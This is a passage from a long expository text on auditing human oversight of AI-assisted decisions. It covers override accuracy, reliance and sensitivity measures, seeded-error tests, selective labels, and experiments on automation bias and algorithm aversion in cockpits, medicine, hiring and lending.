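Both have an *override rate* (overrides divided by cases) of 6 per cent, so they agree with the system 94 per cent of the time. But their *override accuracy*, the share of overrides that are right, is 50 per cent for the first and 83 per cent for the second.

The first reviewer corrects five times as many errors as she would by chance. Only one recommendation in ten is wrong, so 60 overrides picked at random would correct about 6 errors and spoil about 54 right answers, while hers correct 30 and spoil 30. Her overrides still leave accuracy unchanged, because each right override gains one correct decision and each wrong override loses one. Overrides raise accuracy only when more than half of them are right.

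Reviewers must choose their overrides well to improve on a system that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was right in 75 per cent of cases. The participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, correcting errors in 9.7 per cent and replacing right answers with wrong ones in 20.8 per cent. Their accuracy was therefore 75 + 9.7 − 20.8 = 63.9 per cent, lower than if they had accepted all the advice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations check how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

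The formula compares the reviewer with the system acting alone. It doesn't show whether the advice helped her, since she might have done even worse without it. The used-car experiment doesn't show this either, because every group had advice.

Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a company for which turning away a good worker has one cost and hiring a bad one has another. Suppose these are $10,000 and $30,000. If the software recommends rejection and the manager hires anyway, she saves $10,000 when she is right and loses $30,000 when she is wrong, so she needs to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If the software recommends hiring and she refuses, being right more than 25 per cent of the time is enough. In general,

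override accuracy needed = cost of the mistake she might make / (that cost + cost of the mistake she might correct)

With equal costs, this comes to one-half. The same rule produced the 7/3 threshold for the 100 high-risk files with no dates. An auditor should calculate override accuracy separately for each direction. A manager whose refusals are right only 40 per cent of the time scores poorly when both directions are combined, but with these costs her refusals save the company money.

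### What she would have decided alone

A reviewer who agrees with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the computer when her own judgement differs from its recommendation. Suppose a loan officer's own judgement matches the software's in 900 of 1,000 applications. If she follows the software in 80 of the other 100, her reliance is 80 per cent and her final agreement rate is 98 per cent. If she follows it in only 20, her reliance drops to 20 per cent, but her agreement rate drops only to 92 per cent.

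Measuring who is deciding requires a record of the person's judgement before she sees the computer's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible results when her first judgement and the advice differ and one of the two is right.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her own | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance |
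| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her own | Incorrect self-reliance |

How to fix a reviewer's poor result depends on what she could have known. Suppose she and the software disagree on 100 cases and the software is right in 70. She follows it in 70 cases, but her choices are unrelated to whether it is right. On average she gets 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 right. If nothing in the files shows who is right, her best policy is to follow the software every time and get 70, so she loses 12 by relying on it too little. If the files do show who is right, she could get all 100 while still following the software 70 times, so she loses 42 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first kind of loss reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the software more would recover the whole loss if the files are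 uninformative, but only 12 of the 42 if they show who is right.

For estimates, such as a price or a length of stay, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a hospital manager expects to need 40 beds, the software recommends 60 and she settles on 55, the weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way from her estimate to the software's. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

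The weight doesn't measure whether changing her estimate made it more accurate. If the hospital turns out to need 60 beds, her error shrank from 20 to 5, but if it needs 45, her error grew from 5 to 10. The formula also fails when the advice equals her first estimate, because it divides by zero, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. Averages can mislead too, because an average of 0.5 could come from a department where everyone moves halfway toward the software's advice, or from one where half the staff copy it and the other half ignore it.

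Asking for a first judgement can change the final one. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their initial guess, and note that many real decisions don't include this step. A reviewer tested this way may therefore seem more independent than she is when the recommendation is already on the screen as she opens the file. This caveat applies to much of the research, since Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies collected a first judgement. If an office adds the step permanently, hurried staff might also start entering anything just to reach the recommendation.

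### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer may let many errors through because she can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or because she can but is reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from background noise, distinguishes these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people watching for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

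Imagine that every recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, or *d′*, is the distance between the group averages, and it is zero if she can't tell them apart at all. Her *response threshold* is how suspicious a case has to look before she overrides. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups,

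*d′* = *z*(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − *z*(share of right recommendations overridden)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. In the earlier example, the first reviewer overrode 30 of 100 wrong recommendations and 30 of 900 right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.3. The second overrode 50 of 100 and 10 of 900, for a *d′* of about 2.3.

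Suppose their boss orders the first reviewer to catch as many errors as the second. If her sensitivity stays the same, she can only do this by lowering her threshold. She would then correct 50 errors but change about 86 right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy would fall from 90 to 86.4 per cent. If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, she would do better to raise her threshold and override only the roughly 24 most suspicious cases. That would correct about 15 errors, introduce about 9 and bring accuracy to 90.6 per cent. Urging this reviewer to be more vigilant can easily make her less accurate, whereas showing her better evidence on the screen might raise her sensitivity.

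The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how serious each mistake would be, and it should change from case to case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that someone aided by a warning system should use two thresholds, one for when the system raises an alert and a stricter one for when it doesn't. For example, a security officer should need less evidence to search a bag that the scanner has flagged than one it hasn't.

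The used-car experiment shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of sensitivity. The plainest display gave only the overall advice, while the fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations. Accuracy was 61.8 per cent with the plainest display and 66.9 per cent with the fullest. With the fullest display, people accepted right advice more often (77.4 per cent instead of 67.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent instead of 43.8). The pooled figures give a *d′* of roughly 0.3 for the plainest display and 0.4 for the fullest, both very low. Mishra and colleagues concluded that people had simply become more willing to agree, which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends evaluating responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

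Low sensitivity isn't necessarily the reviewer's fault. With the undated files, everyone's *d′* would have been zero. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight that covers whether the overseer has the relevant information, notices it, interprets it correctly and can act on it. A reviewer may spot an error but lack the permission or time to correct it, and counting overrides would make it look as if she had missed it.

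### Seeded errors

Calculating sensitivity requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. One solution is for a tester to put a *seeded error*, a recommendation known to be wrong, in the reviewer's queue and see whether she catches it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether people detect errors. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has told the staff about automation bias. Testing shows whether the staff catch errors, but it costs far more and the results may not apply in another workplace.

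The test also needs sound cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers, but its design would work for people too. Each paper comes in four versions. One is clean, to count false alarms, and the other three each contain four errors, one of each type, such as a mathematical slip or a bad citation. Each type of error is subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. Spreading the twelve errors over three copies keeps them fairly rare in each, as they probably are in real papers.

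Seeded errors can differ from natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test made only of altered numbers would have missed this weakness. In a hospital, such a test might show that nurses reliably spot a wrong dose, but not whether they notice that an allergy is missing from the record. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the system that caught 71 errors could also have raised a handful of false alarms or hundreds.

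Testing reviewers with seeded errors also has practical problems. If a reviewer misses a seeded error, someone has to catch it before it affects a real person. Reviewers who know that a test is under way may also look harder than usual, particularly if errors suddenly become more common.

Small tests leave much uncertainty about a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, her measured rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. The result fits someone who misses most errors almost as well as someone who catches three in four. If she catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. Even a perfect score on 20 errors is consistent with a reviewer who misses about one in seven. To get a useful estimate for one person, an office could add one seeded error a day for most of a year. It could instead pool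 the results of a whole team, but then it could not rank the members.

### Ninety seconds a case

The time a reviewer has for each case is easier to measure. If she handles 300 cases in a 7.5-hour day without breaks, she has an average of 90 seconds to open each file, read it, decide and record the decision. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can read at most 45 a day. An organisation that gives her 300 has in effect decided that she won't read most of them properly, even if her job description requires it.

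Workload can therefore show that careful review of every case is impossible, but a low average time per case doesn't rule out careful review of some. The same reviewer could spend one minute on each of 280 routine cases and have eight and a half minutes left for each of the other 20. This is sensible if she can tell which 20 need the extra time. If the system picks them, she depends on it to find its own mistakes. The auditor needs to see how review times vary and which cases got the most time.

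Longer times don't prove better checking either, since a file can stay open while the reviewer answers the phone. A log can also show that a reviewer checked the work even though the checks missed the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible failure. The researchers recorded what the participants did and where they looked. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them or saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

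### Changing the advice at random

None of these measures shows directly how many decisions would have changed if the recommendation had been different. An experimenter can measure this by assigning the advice at random. Suppose managers see "hire" on a random half of a large pile of applications and "do not hire" on the other half. If they hire 70 per cent of the first half and 30 per cent of the second, the advice must have caused the difference, because the two halves should be alike in everything else.

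In McLaughlin and Spiess's classification, a manager may comply with the recommendation for a given applicant, ignore it, or react perversely by moving away from it. If nobody reacts perversely, the managers would hire about 30 per cent of the applicants and reject another 30 per cent whatever the software recommended. The recommendation would determine the outcome for the remaining 40 per cent. This measure comes closest to showing who is deciding, and it does not require knowing which decisions were right.

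For the same reason, it can't show whether 40 per cent is too much or too little, which depends on whether the software or the managers judge those applicants better. It also holds only for the system as tested. McLaughlin and Spiess note that people interpret a recommendation according to how the system gives them overall, so managers who discover that the advice is random will presumably stop following it. Few employers could defend giving random advice about real applicants. Showing genuine advice on a random half of cases and none on the rest is easier to justify, but it measures the effect of having the advice at all.

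Another option is to randomise which system people use. McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned participants to different recommendation algorithms and asked them to make 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, the software had the applicant's personality type, and both mattered to the decision. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. With it, they outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm acting alone. The most accurate recommendations may therefore not be the best ones to show someone who has information the software lacks, and finding out requires testing them with people.

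### The outcomes nobody sees

An outcome audit compares decisions with what happened later, such as whether borrowers repaid. It examines the system's real errors under ordinary working conditions, which seeded errors can only imitate. It should cover agreements as well as overrides, because when a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, there is no disagreement to draw attention to the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

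The decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Unless a judge releases a defendant, the court can't learn whether he would return for trial, and an employer sees only the work of people it hired. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*.

Suppose software recommends jailing 200 defendants until their trials. A judge jails 140 of them and releases 60, of whom 12 fail to return to court. If an override counts as right when the defendant returns, 48 of her 60 overrides were right, an override accuracy of 80 per cent. This figure leaves out cases where the software recommends release and she jails the defendant, because nobody can observe whether that defendant would have returned.

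The 20 per cent failure rate among the defendants she released also can't be applied to all 200. She presumably released the ones who seemed safest, perhaps because of something she noticed in the courtroom that isn't in the data. The number who would have failed to return could be anywhere from 12 (6 per cent), if all 140 jailed defendants would have come back, to 152 (76 per cent), if none would. The audit therefore can't show whether the software's 200 recommendations were mostly sound or mostly mistaken. A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

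A lender can narrow it by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses, much as the insurer in the earlier example could check a sample of unflagged claims. A court can't release people at random for an audit, but it may assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges are more lenient than others. If one judge releases 80 per cent of defendants and another releases 60 per cent, the first judge's cases show what happens to many defendants the second would have jailed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* develops quasi-experimental methods for measuring the accuracy of bail decisions when outcomes are missing in this way, and estimates that 90 per cent of the judges it covers did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Comparing judges can't show what would have happened to defendants whom every judge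 would jail, so any figure for them has to come from an assumption.

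## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

Experimenters who make up the cases know the right answer to all of them, including those that an audit of real decisions would never cover. They can also choose when the computer will be wrong. Researchers have used such experiments to study automation bias since the 1990s, and some of the earliest were run in simulated cockpits.

### False alarms in the cockpit

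By the late 1990s, airliners had computers that monitored the engines and alerted the crew to faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly a simulator in which this automation sometimes failed, and looked for two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong prompt without checking the other evidence, or in spite of it, as when a driver follows her satnav the wrong way down a one-way street. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it, as when a driver runs out of petrol because the warning light failed, even though the fuel gauge read empty.

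Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of fire they could check, yet nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" signs they expected but that had not been there. A reviewer's account of what she checked is therefore weak evidence that she checked it. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

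In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether people would have missed the same things without any automation. Eighty students did a simple flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the symbol passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false prompt on another six.

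Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six false prompts, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall than students without it. The figures for the 12 failures in the table below come from subtracting her averages.

| Average number correct | 88 events the aid got right | 12 events the aid got wrong | All 100 |
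|---|---|---|---|
| Students without the aid | 71.9 | 11.8 | 83.7 |
| Students with the aid | 83.0 | 5.6 | 88.7 |

With the aid, these students got about 11 responses right that they would otherwise have missed, and about 6 wrong that they would otherwise have got right. An employer who looked only at the total would therefore be right to install it. But their total was close to the 88 they would have got by following the aid every time, so their own monitoring added very little.

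The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it gave correct directions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Apparently a person can expect a computer to be wrong in nearly one case in five and still not check it.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a second person watch the instruments reduced neither kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every prompt. Students who were taught about the two errors followed 2.6 of the six false prompts, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The difference makes sense because even a false prompt shows students when to check something. Without a prompt, they can catch an event only by watching everything, which the aid was supposed to make unnecessary.

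### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Radiologists have the skill and habit of checking, which students in a psychology laboratory may lack. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

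| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy when the computer's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists assessed more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the beginners did, but they still got most of them wrong.

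Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make mistakes harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

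Physicians given the sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent and those given the flawed set 73.3, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Three of the recommendations were sound in both sets, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All of them had access to it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better without it. They had also all taken the course, which may have helped somewhat but clearly didn't prevent the drop in scores.

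Neither experiment recorded what the doctors thought before they saw the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded experts' initial judgements of whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, a net loss of nine correct answers that lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

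The paper reports automation bias in 38 of 560 cases, or 7 per cent. This is low partly because the 560 include every case where the AI was right or the expert had already made the mistake. Only an expert who started out right and then saw wrong advice could make this error, so the rate among those cases must be higher. Time pressure did not change the 7 per cent rate, but the estimates affected by automation bias were further from the truth under time pressure.

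### Who resists, and when

Some people follow wrong advice much less than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check the advice against, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent.

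Kahn and colleagues think military training and familiarity with AI may explain this gap. Skill at the task is a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds. The public got 52 per cent, about what they would get by guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to her answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025.

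They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. But they counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. This seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with it, so the figure shouldn't be read as a rate of algorithm aversion.

People can also be more likely to accept wrong advice when correcting it takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong were more likely to accept wrong figures. An office that requires a written justification for every override, but not for agreement, creates the same incentive.

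Paying workers for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a worker's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate. But scepticism may not help with a system that is nearly always right.

### Permission to adjust

An organisation may keep a person in charge partly so that others will accept the computer. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether this increases acceptance and how it affects the decisions. Their 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had scored on a national mathematics test, given nine facts about each pupil such as favourite subject and family background. Participants made 20 predictions in blocks of five. Before each block, they chose to receive estimates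 from either a statistical model or another person.

The researchers had picked estimates that differed by no more than two percentiles, so the choice of source made almost no difference to the number. They told participants that each source was off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could change it as much as they liked.

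Participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they couldn't change its estimate and 73 per cent of the time when they could. Being allowed to adjust the estimate also raised their confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100.

People's adjustments made the predictions less accurate. People were less likely to change an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did change a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it by less. They also stayed closer to the model's estimates than to the human ones, although the numbers were nearly identical. Predictions based on the model's estimates were slightly less accurate than those based on human estimates, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

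Sele and Chugunova see a trade-off between getting people to use an algorithm and getting accurate decisions. However, their participants had no information that the model lacked, because it used the same nine facts. If a pupil with an ordinary profile did unusually badly on the day, the estimate would be far off and participants couldn't tell from the screen. The experiment is therefore a good test of reviewers who know nothing the system doesn't know. A teacher who had taught the pupil for a year could have adjusted the estimate much better.

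### A discriminatory adviser

Reviewers bring preferences as well as knowledge to a decision, which matters when their task is to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a borrowed sum to return to the lender.

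The researchers trained software to predict the results. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if they chose well. 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with the software which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

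The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This weak influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. A weak influence can have this effect if it always favours the same group. Suppose professionals choose the woman in 52 of every 100 decisions between a man and a woman. If the AI switches four of those 52 decisions to the man, they choose the woman in only 48,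 although the other 96 decisions stay the same.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, because most would have earned more by following the AI every time. That comparison probably overstates how good the advice was, because the software had learned from the results of the same 528 applicants and would do worse on new ones. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none. So the fair AI didn't restrain prejudiced reviewers, but it also didn't give them a more precise tool, which had been one of the researchers' concerns.

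Thirteen of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops afterwards. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They would let an AI analyse data but doubted that it could rate an interview. They also wanted to know when they should override it, and complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out. If an employer's guidelines conflict with preventing discrimination, a law that relies on these reviewers to prevent it needs them to go against their employer.

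### Rejecting right advice

Failing to follow good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice, but it gets less attention, perhaps because people tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

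The term algorithm aversion comes from forecasting experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. In most of them, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw how accurate a statistical model's predictions were, some saw how accurate their own were, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's forecasts or on human ones. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it forecast better than they did and many of them had just seen it do so.

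Dietvorst and his colleagues suggested that people forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a computer's. For example, if a model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a manager in 70, a manager who permanently stops using the model after seeing it make one mistake will then make 30 mistakes per 100 cases instead of 20.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. They gave people identical advice on tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph, and told them it came from either an algorithm or other people. Participants relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. When people could choose between an algorithm's advice and another person's, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's, according to Sele and Chugunova.

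The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Most participants in the appreciation experiments hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people in the 2015 experiments who had no feedback on the model were also either indifferent or preferred it. Being told about errors seems to put people off a model less than watching them happen, since Sele and Chugunova's participants knew that the model was off by 15 to 20 percentiles and still mostly chose it.

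Whether people reject an algorithm also depends on what they can choose instead. A person who prefers her own forecast to an algorithm's may dislike algorithms, or she may just overrate herself, since people generally give anyone's advice less weight than their own opinion. Sele and Chugunova avoided this problem by offering two outside sources, and they found no aversion to the algorithm. Logg and her colleagues found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

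Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people were less averse to using an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. The 7-point increase that Sele and Chugunova found is consistent with this.

A typical office reviewer is an experienced professional who compares the system with her own judgement and hears about its worst mistakes from colleagues, which favours aversion. But she also has a long queue, and every override takes extra work, which favours automation bias. She can therefore ignore the system on the cases she cares about and approve the rest without looking.

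### When the pair beats both

Human review is usually meant to produce better decisions than either the person or the system would make alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

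People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Combining them also lowered performance on tasks where people had to make decisions and raised it on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image.

A plausible explanation is that someone who is better at a task than the computer can usually tell when its advice is worth taking. Someone who is worse at it has to recognise the few cases where she is right and the computer is wrong, and her weakness at the task makes them hard to spot. The hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess shows that people can recognise such cases, since its participants, who had information the software lacked, did better than the best algorithm acting alone.

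The 106 experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them used language models like today's. Later trials with doctors fit the pattern so far. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether a language model helped physicians in general and emergency medicine to diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 physicians. Those who could use the model as well as the usual resources had a median score of 76 per cent, and the rest had 74. The difference could easily be chance, even though the model on its own scored 16 points more than the physicians without it.

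*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later research. In a trial on the treatment of patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with the usual resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. Recent reviews find that language models improve doctors' diagnoses on average, but that the effects differ greatly between studies and there is a substantial risk that disappointing results went unpublished.

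In these trials, the researchers wrote up each case and gave the model and the doctor the same text. With a real patient, someone has to examine him, notice that he is limping and decide to record it. A written case removes most of the information that only the doctor would have and that could give her a reason to override the model, so the trials test doctors where they have least to add. They therefore don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor. They are better evidence about reviewers who see only the file, as many do in banks and public offices.

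### Outside the laboratory

Many participants in these experiments had no reason to care whether they got the answer right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by working fast, unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no automation bias, experts did tasks from their own field. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker. But the mammogram experiment is a strong counterexample, so expertise and a familiar task don't guarantee that people will catch wrong advice.

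Error rates in the laboratory are also unrealistically high. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, the mammogram software on 12 of 40 suggestions, and the altered ChatGPT on three of six cases. Researchers need this many errors to measure how people respond to them in an hour, but people behave differently when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people miss more of an aid's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

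An experiment may therefore overstate the number of errors that get through and understate the share that reviewers miss. If 300 of 1,000 recommendations in an experiment are wrong and a reviewer misses half, 150 errors get through. If only 10 in 1,000 are wrong in practice and she misses nine, far fewer errors get through, but she catches only one in ten.

The students in Skitka's experiment flew a simulator for just over an hour, which is too short to show how a reviewer would change over several years of using a system. She might learn exactly where it goes wrong, or that checking it is hardly ever worth the trouble.

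Participants in laboratory experiments also don't answer to a manager. A participant who wrongly overrides the computer's advice loses a few francs, while an employee who does so might have to explain herself to her boss, who would probably never have asked if she had wrongly followed the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and accountability, all of which employers set.

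Trials in working hospitals avoid some of these problems. In one, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors with help from a chatbot were copying its assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without it, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against copying, but the doctors could have written the same notes whether they checked every assessment carefully or never read one.

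## Experiments on displays and procedures meant to keep people judging

An employer that can't tell whether its reviewers check the computer's advice may try to arrange the work to make them check it. It could have them give their own answer first, show them reasons for the advice, take bad options off the screen, train them, or send them only the doubtful cases. Most experiments on these remedies have had disappointing results. Making people judge first helped them catch errors in one experiment but not in a later one with physicians. Written reasons have mostly made people agree with the advice more often without making them more accurate. Removing options raised accuracy only when it left people with no choice to make. Sending reviewers fewer cases could work better, but only if somebody can predict where the errors are.

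A remedy should raise reviewers' sensitivity to wrong advice, but several of those below only move their threshold for disagreeing.

### Judging first

*Cognitive forcing* is a step, at the moment of decision, that interrupts quick habitual thinking and makes a person analyse the case. Hospitals used such steps long before they had AI, including checklists and rules that a doctor must explicitly rule out one other diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to computer advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each of the computer's explanations on its merits, and instead decide whether to follow its advice based on a general opinion of how good it is.

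Their 199 participants were online workers who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Two ordinary displays showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three forcing displays made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before it appeared. A sixth display had no AI.

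The table gives the share of meals for which people found the right ingredient to remove.

| Display | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing step first | 57% | 27% |

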